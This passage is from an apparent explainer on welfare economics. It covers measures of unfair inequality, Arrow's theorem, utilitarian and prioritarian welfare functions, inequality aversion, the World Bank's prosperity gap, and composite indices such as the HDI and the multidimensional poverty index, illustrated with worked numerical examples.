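Oddly, adding a concern for poverty lowers the poorest household's fair income from 20 to 18, because the method gives poor people nothing beyond the line. The gains owed to their type go to its members who were not poor, and the household with 30 ends up with more than anyone else. The index also falls, from 0.19 to 0.17. The effect is less extreme in a real type, which has many members above the line. But the rule that a poor person's fair income is exactly the poverty line is hard to defend when unequal opportunity helped make that person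 poor.

The World Economic Forum's *These are the factors leading to unfair inequality* (2018) uses 2010 data from 31 European countries and divides people into 36 types. It reports that an average of 17.6% of inequality was unfair when both poverty and unequal opportunity were counted, about twice the share for unequal opportunity alone. Hufe, Kanbur and Peichl's column *Measuring Unfair Inequality* puts the combined share at 7% in the Netherlands and 32% in Italy.

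The published version of *Measuring Unfair Inequality* (Hufe, Kanbur and Peichl, 2022) finds that unfair inequality in the United States has grown along with total inequality since 1980, mainly because parents' education and occupation now matter more for their children's incomes. In 2010 the United States was among the most unfair of the 32 countries compared. In the most unfair European countries, by contrast, Hufe attributes much of the unfairness to poverty after the 2008 financial crisis.

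The 2018 version described the rise in American inequality during the 1980s and early 1990s as largely fair, because unfairness accounted for only 39% of it. Unfair inequality still grew faster than fair inequality, since it had been only about a sixth of the total in 1969.

### Weighing opportunity against income

An index of unfair inequality has the same limitation as the Gini: it can improve because advantaged people lose. Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare*, instead propose a social welfare function that counts both how much people have and how unequal their opportunities are. They derive it from axioms about how to rank societies, of which the main ones are:

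- *Pareto*: if every type's distribution of income is at least as good as before, society is at least as good, and if one is better, society is better.
- *Separability*: a type with the same distribution in two societies does not affect which of them ranks higher.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which type has which distribution.
- *Aversion to unequal opportunity*: replacing the distributions of two types with the average of the two never makes society worse.

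Suppose that everyone earns either $1 or $2, and that 80% of rich parents' children earn $2 but only 60% of poor parents' children do. If the two types are equally large, the last axiom implies that a society where 70% of each type earn $2 is at least as good, although the overall income distribution is the same.

Anonymity is more contentious because it implies that a society where rich and poor families always swap places is no better than one where they never do. Wienand and colleagues accept that this rules out some plausible egalitarian views, and explain that they are judging individuals' opportunities, not the fortunes of families over time. Judging families over time can give a very different ranking. *In Praise of Snapshots* (Kanbur 2019) cites a result that constant swapping produces less inequality between family lines than equal chances for everyone do, because each family takes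 its turn at being rich.

A further axiom concerns what happens when the same equal-opportunity distribution is blended into two societies: their ranking must not depend on which such distribution it is. Together with some technical conditions, and the requirement that the ranking stay the same if all incomes change in proportion, the axioms lead to this formula:

V = −(1/θ) × ln Σ q × e^(−θU)

Here q is a type's share of the population, U is that type's average log income, and θ measures aversion to unequal opportunity. At θ = 0, V is the average log income of the whole population, so the division into types makes no difference. As θ grows, worse-off types get more weight, until only the worst-off type counts.

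Raising e to the power V converts V into an equivalent income. The table gives this income for Early with the types used above, and for the same five incomes regrouped so that the children of less educated parents have 10, 30 and 100 and the others have 20 and 40.

| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | Only the worst-off type counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types as above | 29.9 | 25.4 | 22.8 | 18.2 |
| Types regrouped | 29.9 | 29.9 | 29.9 | 28.3 |

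Every measure that ignores types, including the Gini and the poverty rate, is the same in both rows. With the original types and θ at 2, the disadvantaged type makes up 60% of households but receives 95% of the weight.

The logarithm also makes V sensitive to inequality within a type. If the household with 30 gave 5 to the household with 10, V would rise, even though both are of the same type, with less educated parents. Gaps due to effort therefore lower V, although they do not affect the ex ante index.

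Wienand and colleagues applied the formula to Americans born from the 1940s to the 1980s, using parents' income to define types. Average log income hardly differed between the cohorts, but the intergenerational elasticity rose from 0.20 to 0.44, with the largest jump between the 1950s and 1960s cohorts. The 1940s cohort ranked best and the 1980s cohort worst at every value of θ, while the order of the other three depended on θ.

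The samples are small enough that, at low values of θ, sampling error leaves more doubt about the ranking than disagreement over θ does. Adjusting for shrinking household size also makes the ranking less clear, because it improves the position of later cohorts. The types leave out race, so the ranking reflects the segregation that many in the 1940s cohort grew up under only as far as it shows up in the link between parents' and children's incomes.

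Regional comparisons were even more sensitive to θ. Among the 50 largest local labour markets, only Boston, Jacksonville and New Orleans kept the same rank for all values from 0 to 2, and none did over the full range. Bridgeport, in Connecticut, ranked 7th and Los Angeles 39th by average log income, but Los Angeles ranked higher than Bridgeport when only the worst-off type mattered. Judging which of the two is fairer therefore requires deciding how much extra weight to give disadvantaged children.

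### Holding people responsible

Measuring effort by rank removes the average effect of circumstances on effort, but it does not explain why one labourer's child studies harder than another. A determinist will say that genes and upbringing explain this too, and that nobody is ultimately responsible for it. Joseph Fishkin compares separating people from their circumstances to peeling an onion. He thinks a person is the accumulated result of interacting with those circumstances, so nothing remains once they are stripped away. If he is right, the 34% of Early's inequality that lies within types is unexplained rather than fair.

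The philosopher Brian Barry made the opposite objection, that a student who works hard because her parents insisted on it has still worked hard and deserves the reward. Roemer's method would compare her only with other students whose parents insisted. The dispute is about whether people can deserve credit for effort without being responsible for what caused it, and statistics cannot resolve that.

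Ferreira and Brunori try to avoid the question by measuring what they call *inherited inequality*. They drop the idea of effort and ask only that incomes be unrelated to characteristics that people inherit at birth. The calculations are the same as before, but the estimates are easier to defend because nobody has to claim that the remaining inequality is fair. People still have to decide which inherited characteristics should count, and Ferreira and Brunori would leave that to democratic debate. Genes and inherited tastes are obvious points of disagreement.

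Another objection is that holding people responsible can be cruel. Elizabeth Anderson's best-known example is an uninsured driver who makes an illegal turn, crashes and is badly hurt. A strict luck egalitarian would have to say that the driver has no claim to treatment, because the injury resulted from a reckless choice. A poverty line prevents the worst outcomes of this kind, but a person who stays just above it may still be worse off for the rest of their life because of one bad decision at twenty.

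The principle can also be too permissive about high incomes. Ferreira and Brunori mention critics who think the enormous pay of the most successful chief executives is open to question. In Early, the gap between 40 and 100 counts as fair because both households had educated parents. A follower of Rawls would still ask whether the institutions that produce such a gap benefit the least advantaged.

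Inequality that counts as fair in one generation can lead to unfair inequality in the next. The households with 10 and 30 have the same circumstances, so the difference between them counts as fair under this method. But their children will grow up with parents whose incomes differ by a factor of three, and any advantage that results will count as unfair. Kanbur concludes that redistributing income between parents can improve mobility, so even people who care only about opportunity have a reason to pay attention to income inequality.

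## Combining people into one measure of welfare

The formula that Wienand and colleagues derived is a social welfare function. Most such functions rank societies only by how well off each person is, without using types or circumstances. Choosing between them therefore means deciding how much one person's gain should count against another's loss.

In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) explains why economists came to want a function that combines people's welfare into one measure. Welfare economics long followed Jeremy Bentham in adding up people's happiness. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins and others persuaded most economists that this had no scientific basis, because "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". Many then relied on the Pareto principle, which cannot rank a change that helps some people and hurts others.

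The American economists Abram Bergson, in 1938, and Paul Samuelson, in 1947, wrote social welfare as a function W(U₁, U₂, …, Uₙ), where each U is one person's well-being. They left the form of W unspecified, so anyone could choose a form according to their own ethics, provided that they stated the value judgement openly. Samuelson thought economists could legitimately work out what follows from a value judgement even if they did not share it.

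### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether a society could build its ranking from nothing more than each person's own ranking of the options. He set conditions that any reasonable method should meet:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the method works whatever preferences people have.
- *Ordering*: it ranks all the options without going round in a circle.
- *Pareto*: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the method.
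- *Independence*: the ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, not on what they think of a third.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no person whose preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no method meets all these conditions. Majority voting, for example, can violate ordering. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carl vote on three ways to divide 90, and each wants as much as possible:

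| | Ann | Bob | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Y | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Z | 30 | 10 | 50 |

Bob and Carl prefer Y to X, Ann and Carl prefer Z to Y, and Ann and Bob prefer X to Z. Each division therefore loses to another by two votes to one. Yet all three contain the same incomes, assigned to different people, so anyone who accepts anonymity will consider them equally good. We cannot learn this from the votes, because they record only which divisions each person prefers.

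Sen concluded that the problem arises because Arrow's framework allows too little information. If Ann wants a tax and Bob opposes it, the framework records the same two rankings whether Ann is starving and Bob is a billionaire or the other way round. Arrow had left out comparisons of well-being between people because, like Robbins, he thought them meaningless.

Sen proved in 1970 that measuring each person's well-being on a separate numerical scale does not avoid Arrow's impossibility theorem. If Ann's scale runs from 0 to 10 and Bob's from 0 to 1,000, we still don't know how to convert one into the other. But if we can tell which of two people is worse off, even without knowing by how much, some rules for combining well-being meet all of Arrow's conditions. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call richer information of this kind the most promising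 escape from the theorem.

Sen answers Robbins's doubt in two ways. First, comparisons can be useful without being exact. We can be confident that the emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, even if we cannot put a number on anyone's feelings. Second, we could compare people's resources or capabilities instead of their feelings, which would avoid Arrow's impossibility result just as well. People who have been poor or oppressed for a long time often learn to want less, so their contentment is a bad guide to how well they live.

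### What each rule has to compare

Most of the debate concerns three functions:

- The *utilitarian sum* adds up everyone's well-being.
- The *prioritarian sum* first transforms each person's well-being, for example by taking its square root, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone worse off.
- *Maximin* looks only at the well-being of the worst-off person.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out which comparisons each measure requires. Maximin requires us to compare *levels*, such as whether Ann is worse off than Bob. The utilitarian sum requires us to compare *units*, such as whether Ann would gain more from a policy than Bob would lose, but we don't need to know which of them is worse off. A prioritarian sum of square roots requires both comparisons and a meaningful zero point for welfare.

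To see why the zero matters, suppose we must give two people either well-being levels of 0 and 16 or levels of 5 each. Moving the zero point down by 9 adds 9 to every figure but changes nobody's life.

| | Unequal option | Equal option |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being, original zero | 0 and 16 | 5 and 5 |
| Sum of square roots | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Well-being, zero moved | 9 and 25 | 14 and 14 |
| Sum of square roots | 8.0 | 7.5 |

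The prioritarian ranking reverses when we move the zero, but wherever we put it, the utilitarian sum is higher for the unequal option and maximin favours the equal one. Prioritarians who use this formula therefore have to say what kind of life has a well-being of zero, and they don't agree on the answer. Formulas like Atkinson's are much easier to apply to income than to well-being because income has an obvious zero.

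In 1978, Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers published a theorem showing how few rules are possible when we can compare levels and units of welfare but have no natural zero. They added three requirements to conditions like Arrow's: the ranking must not depend on who is who (anonymity), people who are indifferent between all the options must not affect it, and the best-off person must not always get their way. Only two kinds of rule meet all these conditions. One is the utilitarian sum, perhaps with a special way of breaking ties. The other is *leximin*, a version of maximin that breaks ties by looking at the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on.

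### Three rules, three rankings

The rules can give conflicting answers about real choices. Suppose for now that the figures for the five households measure well-being instead of income, and add a third economy, Narrow, with a smaller total but a much smaller gap between the best-off and worst-off households.

| | Early | Late | Narrow | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being | 10, 20, 30, 40, 100 | 12, 22, 30, 44, 142 | 25, 36, 36, 36, 49 | |
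| Utilitarian sum | 200 | 250 | 182 | Late, Early, Narrow |
| Sum of square roots | 29.4 | 32.2 | 30.0 | Late, Narrow, Early |
| Maximin | 10 | 12 | 25 | Narrow, Late, Early |

Narrow comes last, second or first, depending on the rule. But all three rules rank Late above Early, despite Late's higher Gini coefficient. So does any other function that obeys the Pareto principle and anonymity, because at every rank the household in Late has at least as much as the one in Early. The result would be less certain if the figures were incomes, since the richest household might use its extra 42 to gain power over the others and make their lives worse.

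Treating the figures as incomes can also change the utilitarian ranking. Suppose each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being, so that well-being is the logarithm of income. Narrow then has the highest utilitarian sum, with an equivalent income of 35.6 against 34.6 for Late. So a utilitarian can favour a much more equal distribution of money without valuing equality.

But the utilitarian sum can also favour giving less to people who have a harder life. Sen's example is a person with a disability who gets less well-being from any given income. Suppose Ann and Bob have 100 to share. Ann's well-being is twice the square root of her income, while Bob, who is disabled, gets only the square root of his.

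| Rule | Ann's income | Bob's income |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 80 | 20 |
| Sum of square roots of well-being | 61 | 39 |
| Sum of logarithms of well-being | 50 | 50 |
| Maximin | 20 | 80 |

Under the utilitarian sum, Bob gets a quarter of Ann's income because he gains less welfare from the same amount. Prioritarians often present their view as the remedy, but it gives Bob more than half of the total income only if it weights the worse-off more strongly than a logarithm of welfare would.

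Maximin has the opposite fault. It ranks Late below an economy where all five households have 12.1, although the poorest household would gain only 0.1 and the other four would lose a combined 189.6. Economists often call maximin "Rawlsian", after Rawls's difference principle, and treat it as the limit of Atkinson's formula as inequality aversion grows. In *Economics as a Moral Science*, Atkinson admitted that economists, including himself, had grossly simplified Rawls. They paid less attention to the basic liberties that he put first, and ignored that his theory was about distributing resources such as income and opportunities, not well-being.

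### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

Bentham never explained why we should add up well-being instead of combining it in some other way. The economist John Harsanyi tried to supply the missing argument in the 1950s by considering choices under risk. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out his main theorem, which has three premises:

1. The ranking of risky prospects from society's point of view obeys the standard axioms of expected utility theory, the usual account of rational choice under risk.
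2. The ranking of prospects from each individual's point of view obeys them too.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, and better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that the overall value of an outcome is a weighted sum of individual utilities. The weights need not be equal, so the claim that everyone counts the same requires a further argument. Harsanyi gave one in a second theorem. He imagined an observer with an equal chance of being each member of society, and argued that this observer would choose the outcome with the highest average utility.

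The third premise, called *ex ante Pareto*, conflicts with giving priority to the worse-off. Suppose that Ann and Bob can either each have a well-being of 9 for certain, or toss a coin that gives the winner 20 and the loser 0. If the value of a prospect to each person is its average well-being, both should prefer the coin toss, which is worth 10 to each. But the sum of the square roots of their well-being is 6 if they each have 9, and only about 4.5 after the toss, whoever wins. A prioritarian who judges final outcomes will therefore refuse a gamble that both have reason to want.

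Harsanyi's defenders consider this a strange way to show concern for Ann and Bob. The economist Marc Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve reply that we should decide as we would with full information. If we knew which of the two would lose, we would be choosing between 9 each and an outcome where that person has nothing and the other has 20. Many of us would choose 9 each, whether the loser was Ann or Bob. Since one of them is certain to lose, it seems odd for our choice to depend on knowing which. This reply convinces people who already give priority to the worse-off, but a utilitarian would choose the unequal outcome even with full information.

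The economist Peter Diamond questioned the first premise. If Ann and Bob have equal claims to a single kidney, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to Ann. Under Harsanyi's theory the coin toss is no better, because one of them gets the kidney either way and the expected sum of welfare is the same.

Sen and the economist John Weymark raised a different objection, that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem may not measure well-being. These utilities come from people's choices between gambles. If Ann is indifferent between 32 for certain and a coin toss between 10 and 100, her utility from 32 is halfway between her utilities from 10 and 100. Her indifference might mean that extra money adds less and less to her well-being, or only that she dislikes risk. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Harsanyi's sum of utilities is then the same as the prioritarian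 sum in the table for Early, Late and Narrow, so his theorem does not show that we should add up well-being itself.

Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before economists studied choice under risk. People could say that one life was better than another, but not that the difference was exactly twice the difference between two other lives. On her view, Harsanyi gave a vague word a precise meaning rather than confusing two quantities, and the dispute is mostly about words. This answers the charge of confusion well, but it also makes Harsanyi's conclusion less of a threat to prioritarians. Some of them could accept his sum, and call themselves utilitarians in his sense, without changing their minds about any distribution of income.

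### Choosing inequality aversion

Applying Atkinson's formula to incomes requires choosing a value for ε. A thought experiment by the economist Arthur Okun helps show what different values imply. A government carries money from a rich person to a poor one in a leaky bucket, and some of it is lost on the way through administrative costs and weaker incentives to work. Okun asked how much could leak out before the transfer stopped being worthwhile.

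An extra dollar for someone with income y has a weight of y^(−ε), so at ε = 2 it counts 100 times as much for someone with a tenth of another person's income. Taking $100 from the richer person and delivering $1 to the poorer one would therefore leave total welfare unchanged.

| ε | Largest acceptable loss, one income twice the other | Largest acceptable loss, one income ten times the other |
|---|---|---|
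| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 68% |
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 65% | 97% |
| 2 | 75% | 99% |

These figures apply only to small transfers, because the weights change as the incomes get closer. Suppose a household with 100 gives up 50 to help a household with 10. At ε = 1, the transfer leaves total welfare unchanged if 10 of the 50 arrives, which is a loss of 80%, compared with 90% for a small transfer.

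Many people who accept a 75% loss when one person is twice as rich as the other hesitate to accept a 99% loss when one is ten times as rich. The formula ties the two answers together, so these people must change one answer or give up the formula.

The choice of ε is partly factual. A dollar may count for more when it goes to a poor person because it does more for that person's well-being, or because we give extra moral weight to people who are badly off, so two people can agree on ε for different reasons. If well-being is proportional to the square root of income, a utilitarian should set ε at 0.5. A prioritarian who accepts the same fact but adds up the square roots of well-being should set it at 0.75.

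Published estimates of inequality aversion vary widely. *Simple Distribution Sensitive Welfare Measures* (Kraay, Lakner and colleagues, 2025) cites a cross-country study by Stanislaw Kot and Piotr Paradowski with an average of 1.92. Surveys by Olivier Sterck, one of Kraay's co-authors, produced averages of 2.11 among experts and 2.41 among the public in Kenya, India, South Africa and the United States. Maya Eden and Luis Freitas inferred lower values from what people buy, with 0.6 to 1.2 for the United States and up to 1.6 for poorer countries. When one person is ten times as rich as another, the lowest of these figures makes a small transfer to the poorer person acceptable even if 75% of the money is lost along the way, and the highest even if 99.6% is lost.

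Governments have chosen values between these extremes for cost-benefit analysis. The British Treasury's *Green Book* has used 1.3, and American guidance from 2023, withdrawn in 2025, used 1.4. Both numbers are estimates of how quickly extra income loses its value to the person who receives it. They include no extra priority for the worse-off, so a prioritarian should consider them too low.

Economists also often use 2 for people's aversion to risk with their own money. That value is relevant if we follow Harsanyi and imagine having an equal chance of being anyone. Otherwise, it isn't obvious that a person's caution about their own future should determine how much a society sacrifices for its poorest members.

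### The welfare gap

Atkinson's measures have existed since 1970, but few people outside universities use them. Kraay and colleagues searched the documents of the main development banks and found 15,492 that mentioned average income and 122 that mentioned Atkinson's index. They attribute the low use to the complicated formulas and unfamiliar units of existing measures, so they looked for a measure that gives more weight to gains to the poor and is easy to explain.

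Two properties make a measure of welfare simple. A country's figure should be the average of its regions' figures, weighted by population, and the result should be in units of income. Average income is provably the only measure with both properties, apart from trivial variations such as subtracting a constant. Average income does not respond to transfers from rich to poor, so no measure with both properties satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle.

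Equivalent income, for example, is in dollars, but averaging the figures for separate groups does not give the figure for everyone. If half the population has an equivalent income of 10 and the other half 100, the figure for everyone at ε = 2 is about 18, while the average of the two is 55. The average of the square roots of incomes can be averaged across groups, but its unit, the square root of a dollar, is hard for most people to interpret.

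Kraay and colleagues escaped by also allowing a ratio of two incomes as the unit. If the measure may use only one reference income, there is then just one that satisfies Pigou-Dalton, the *welfare gap*:

welfare gap = (1/n) Σ z/y

z is the reference income and y is each person's actual income. The result is the average factor by which incomes must be multiplied to reach the reference level, so a lower figure is better. It resembles the poverty measure that the same researchers proposed, but people above the reference level count as less than 1 instead of exactly 1. With z at 40, the gap for Early is (4 + 2 + 1.33 + 1 + 0.4)/5 = 1.75, and the poorest household accounts for almost half of the total. The gap is 1.54 for Late and 1.15 for Narrow. Changing z rescales these figures without changing their order.

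*A New Distribution Sensitive Index for Measuring Welfare, Poverty, and Inequality* (Kraay, Lakner and colleagues, 2023) proposed that the World Bank use this measure to track "shared prosperity", instead of income growth among the poorest 40% of each country. The bank adopted it as the *prosperity gap*, with a reference income of $25 a day. The world's gap fell from 11.1 in 1990 to 5.0 in 2019. It improved faster than average income grew (2.7% a year compared with 1.5%), mainly because incomes in China and India grew so fast. The World Bank researchers calculate that the world's equivalent income in 2019 was 28% of its average income.

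The prosperity gap is the reference income divided by Atkinson's equivalent income at ε = 2. Using it therefore means accepting a loss of up to 99% on a small transfer to someone with a tenth of the giver's income. Kraay and colleagues acknowledge that they settled an ethical question by choosing a simple formula, and being easy to explain does not make a formula fair. They argue that 2 is plausible because several estimates are close to it, but other estimates are much lower.

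The measure is also very sensitive to the lowest incomes in a survey. In 2019 average income was 42% higher in the United States than in France, but the American welfare gap was 1.22 and the French one 0.58. With its present distribution of income, the United States would need three times France's average income to match France's gap. Some of this difference may come from errors in the data, because surveys often miss part of what poor people receive. The researchers count any income below $0.25 a day as $0.25, so each person with an income that low counts as 100. If 0.5% of Americans had recorded incomes that low, they would add 0.5 to the national gap. Kraay and colleagues report that levels and trends in the gap are robust to other plausible minimums, but comparisons between two rich countries need particular caution.

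### What final well-being leaves out

Sen (1977) observed in *On Weights and Measures* that a principle for judging societies also restricts the information used to judge them. Anonymity, for instance, excludes information about who has which level of well-being. All these functions judge a society only by how well off its members are, an approach Sen called *welfarism*.

Social welfare functions of this kind exclude rights. Suppose the poorest household in Late has 12 because the government has banned its religion, while the poorest household in another economy with the same five figures has 12 because of a bad harvest. Every such function gives the two economies the same score.

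Sen also showed that rights can conflict with the Pareto principle. In his example, two men he calls Lewd and Prude have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than leave it unread. Each man has a right to decide about his own reading:

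1. If the choice is between Lewd reading the book and nobody reading it, Lewd decides, so Lewd reading it ranks higher.
2. If the choice is between Prude reading it and nobody reading it, Prude decides, so nobody reading it ranks higher.
3. Both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so by the Pareto principle that ranks higher.

The ranking is circular. One response is to disregard preferences about other people's private lives. Another is to say that a right lets Prude leave the book unread but does not determine how society should rank the results. Either way, we need to know more than how satisfied the two men are.

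In *What is the general Welfare?*, Manski (2025) finds it puzzling that Sen considers welfarism restrictive. People may want their society to be fair or to respect rights, and a welfare function can count those wishes as part of their well-being. However, this makes the importance of a right depend on how many people care about it. If most people in Late were happy with the ban on the poorest household's religion, their satisfaction would count in favour of the ban. Manski accepts that some people will want discrimination and that his approach can include their preferences too.

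A measure based only on people's welfare also ignores what they deserve and how they got what they have. It gives two equally miserable prisoners the same weight, even if one committed murder and the other is innocent. It counts a fortune the same whether its owner built a business or stole one, though for Nozick the justice of a holding depends on how it was acquired.

Under anonymity, the ranking also doesn't depend on who changed places. All three rules rank Late above Early even if the household that had 100 in Early is the one with 12 in Late. We may not mind if that household lost its money in a fair contest. But if the government confiscated its farm and gave it to a minister who now has 142, the family has a serious complaint that the ranking doesn't reflect.

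## Combining indicators, or leaving them apart

No measure based only on people's well-being can capture everything that makes an economy unjust, so people who judge economies usually use several indicators. They can combine these into a single number, called a *composite index*, or publish them side by side as a *dashboard*. The simplest index would put inequality, poverty, mobility and the educational gap on a common scale and average them.

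### Why not average the four

Such an average would count some facts twice. Inequality and poverty are both calculated from the same list of incomes, so one event can change both. If the richest household in Late gives 9 to the poorest, the Gini coefficient falls from 0.45 to 0.39, and the headcount ratio at a poverty line of 21 falls from 20% to zero. Mobility measures how children's incomes relate to their parents', and the educational gap is one cause of later mobility. A country whose poor children do badly at school would lose points for the gap now and again in thirty years, when those children's incomes lower its mobility.

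Counting twice is sometimes justified. Someone may object to poverty because people go hungry and to inequality because it gives the rich power over others. The transfer of 9 then does some good in both respects.

Treating two indicators as independent is a mistake when they are symptoms of the same injustice. In the earlier calculation, a large income gap was twice as common in unjust economies as in just ones, and seeing it raised the probability of injustice from 30% to 46%. Suppose the same is true of a large educational gap. If the two gaps were independent signs, seeing both would raise the probability to 63%. But if they always occur together, the second adds no information and the probability should stay at 46%.

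The common scale causes trouble too. Many indices give the worst country 0 and the best country 1. Alkire, Evans and Foster (2025), in *Beyond GDP*, warn that trends in such an index are hard to interpret, because scores also change when the best or worst value changes. Here is an invented example with two indicators:

| | Poverty rate | Absolute mobility | Average score | Average score if C's mobility falls to 20% |
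|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 10% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Country B | 20% | 60% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Country C | 30% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

A overtakes B although neither country has changed. C's decline widens the mobility scale, so B's lead of ten percentage points counts for much less than before.

### The Human Development Index

The best-known composite index avoids this problem by fixing the ends of its scales. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published the Human Development Index, or HDI, since 1990. It covers health, education and income, and UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set out the calculation:

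1. Life expectancy scores 0 at 20 years and 1 at 85 years.
2. The education score is the average of two others. One is the schooling that a child starting now can expect, out of 18 years, and the other is the schooling that adults have had, out of 15.
3. Income per person scores 0 at $100 and 1 at $75,000, on a logarithmic scale, so that each extra dollar counts for less.
4. The HDI is the geometric mean of the three scores, which is the cube root of their product.

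In Benin, life expectancy was 60.8 years in 2023 and income was $3,806 per person. The country's scores were 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income, and its HDI was 0.515.

The formula contains an exchange rate between life and money. Suppose life expectancy rises a little and income falls just enough to keep the HDI the same. Because the index multiplies the scores, the health score must have risen by the same percentage as the income score fell. It follows that, for small changes,

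value of one year of life expectancy = Y × ln(Y/100) / (L − 20)

where Y is income per person and L is life expectancy. The table applies this to Benin and to three invented countries.

| | Income per person | Life expectancy | Value of one more year | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very poor country | $800 | 60 | $42 | 5% |
| Benin | $3,806 | 60.8 | $340 | 9% |
| Middle-income country | $20,000 | 75 | $1,930 | 10% |
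| Rich country | $60,000 | 82 | $6,190 | 10% |

In the nine countries with incomes above $75,000, more income does not raise the score, so it cannot make up for a lost year of life.

Martin Ravallion's criticism centred on these exchange rates. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), he calculated that the 2010 index valued an extra year of life expectancy at $0.51 per person in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's income by 52 cents per person and shortened life expectancy by a year would therefore have raised the country's score. The index valued the extra year over 17,000 times more highly in the richest country than in the poorest, though income was only 460 times higher.

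UNDP had made matters worse that year by switching from an ordinary average to the geometric mean, which lowered the value of a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries. The switch was meant to stop a country from fully offsetting a very low score in one dimension with a high score in another. But when a score is close to zero, a tiny gain is a large percentage increase, which under a geometric mean can offset a large loss in another dimension. Zimbabwe's income score was close to zero because its income was barely above the minimum then in use.

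Francisco Rodriguez defended the HDI by arguing that these trade-offs were irrelevant to it and that calculating them was incorrect. In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion (2010) correctly replied that Rodriguez had made a claim about trade-offs himself when he praised the new formula for limiting how far one dimension could substitute for another. UNDP itself has documented the index's influence on policymakers, so the trade-offs matter even if the HDI exists to rank countries rather than to choose policies.

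The 51 cents was an extreme case, and the table shows that the current minimum of $100 gives less absurd results. But the general pattern remains, and it is hard to justify. Rich people pay more for an extra year of life largely because they have more money, and having more money does not make the year worth more to them than it would be to a poor person.

Repairing the formula has proved difficult. Ravallion proposed an index based on work by the economist Satya Chakravarty. In *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, Zambrano (2017) found that this kind of index has more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but ranks countries less sensibly. He also showed how to build an index that avoids both problems.

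*The Poverty-Adjusted Life Expectancy index* (Baland, Cassan and Decerf, 2021) combines poverty and mortality in years of life rather than dollars. This takes one explicit value judgement about how bad a year in poverty is compared with a year lost to early death, and the same weighting applies in Zimbabwe as in Qatar. If a year in poverty is half as bad, life expectancy is 70 and 20% of people are poor, the index is 70 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.2) = 63 years.

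### Counting overlapping hardships

The HDI uses national averages, so it ignores inequality within countries. UNDP also publishes an adjusted version that reduces each score by Atkinson's index with inequality aversion set at 1. The adjustment lowers Nepal's score from 0.622 to 0.437, a loss of 30%. But it treats each dimension separately, so it does not show whether the people who die young are also those with little schooling and low incomes.

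The *multidimensional poverty index* was designed to detect such overlaps. Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed the method behind it, which starts with individual households. The global version uses ten indicators of health, education and living standards, such as whether a household has clean water and whether its children attend school. A household counts as poor if its weighted deprivations add up to at least a third of the total. The index is the share of people who are poor, multiplied by the average share of deprivations they have.

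Suppose two countries have four people each, and the index gives equal weight to schooling, nutrition, clean water and electricity. In the first, one person lacks all four and the others lack none. In the second, each person lacks a different one.

| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| People who lack each item | 25% | 25% |
| People who are poor | 25% | 0% |
| Average share of items that the poor lack | 100% | – |
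| Multidimensional poverty index | 0.25 | 0 |

A dashboard of the four items would be identical for both countries. The index differs, but only because of the cutoff. If lacking one item were enough to count as poor, everyone in the second country would be poor, with a quarter of the deprivations each, and its index would also be 0.25. The cutoff therefore determines how much overlap between deprivations affects the index.

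Alkire and colleagues, who invented this method, compare dashboards, composite indices and counting measures like this one on eight criteria, and conclude that only the counting measures meet all eight. This is generous on at least one criterion, that a measure should not encourage people to exhaust the planet's resources, because they concede that nobody currently checks counting measures for this. The method also needs all the information about a person to come from the same survey, and many countries have no such survey.

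### Where the weights come from

Every index needs weights. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, an independent group of 14 experts appointed by the Secretary-General, describes several ways to choose them in *Counting What Counts* (2026). The report distinguishes between weights derived from data and weights that rest on an explicit value judgement.

Researchers can use statistical methods to set weights without asking anyone what matters. One common technique gives the most weight to indicators that move together. If income, schooling and electricity tend to be high in the same countries, they will dominate the index, and an indicator unrelated to them, such as religious freedom, will get little weight. Another technique gives more weight to a deprivation when fewer people suffer it, so the weight on clean water would fall as more people lost access to it. The expert group notes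 that such methods still involve value judgements, but make them implicit.

Equal weights, as in the HDI, are transparent but arbitrary, and what they mean depends on how each indicator is scaled. If UNDP raised the minimum for life expectancy from 20 years to 40, the implied value of an extra year of life in Benin would almost double, from $340 to about $670, although health would still count for a third of the index. UNDP chose 20 because no country had a lower life expectancy in the twentieth century, which is a sensible reason for a minimum but has no bearing on how much a year of life is worth.

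Experts or public consultations can set the weights instead, which makes the value judgements easier to see and challenge. The results depend on how the organisers phrase the questions and whom they invite. Bhutan's Gross National Happiness Index, for example, gives equal weight to nine domains, including culture, community and time use, so living standards make up only a ninth of it. People in some of the country's poorer regions score higher on the index than people in its prosperous towns. Economists choosing the weights would probably have given income a larger share.

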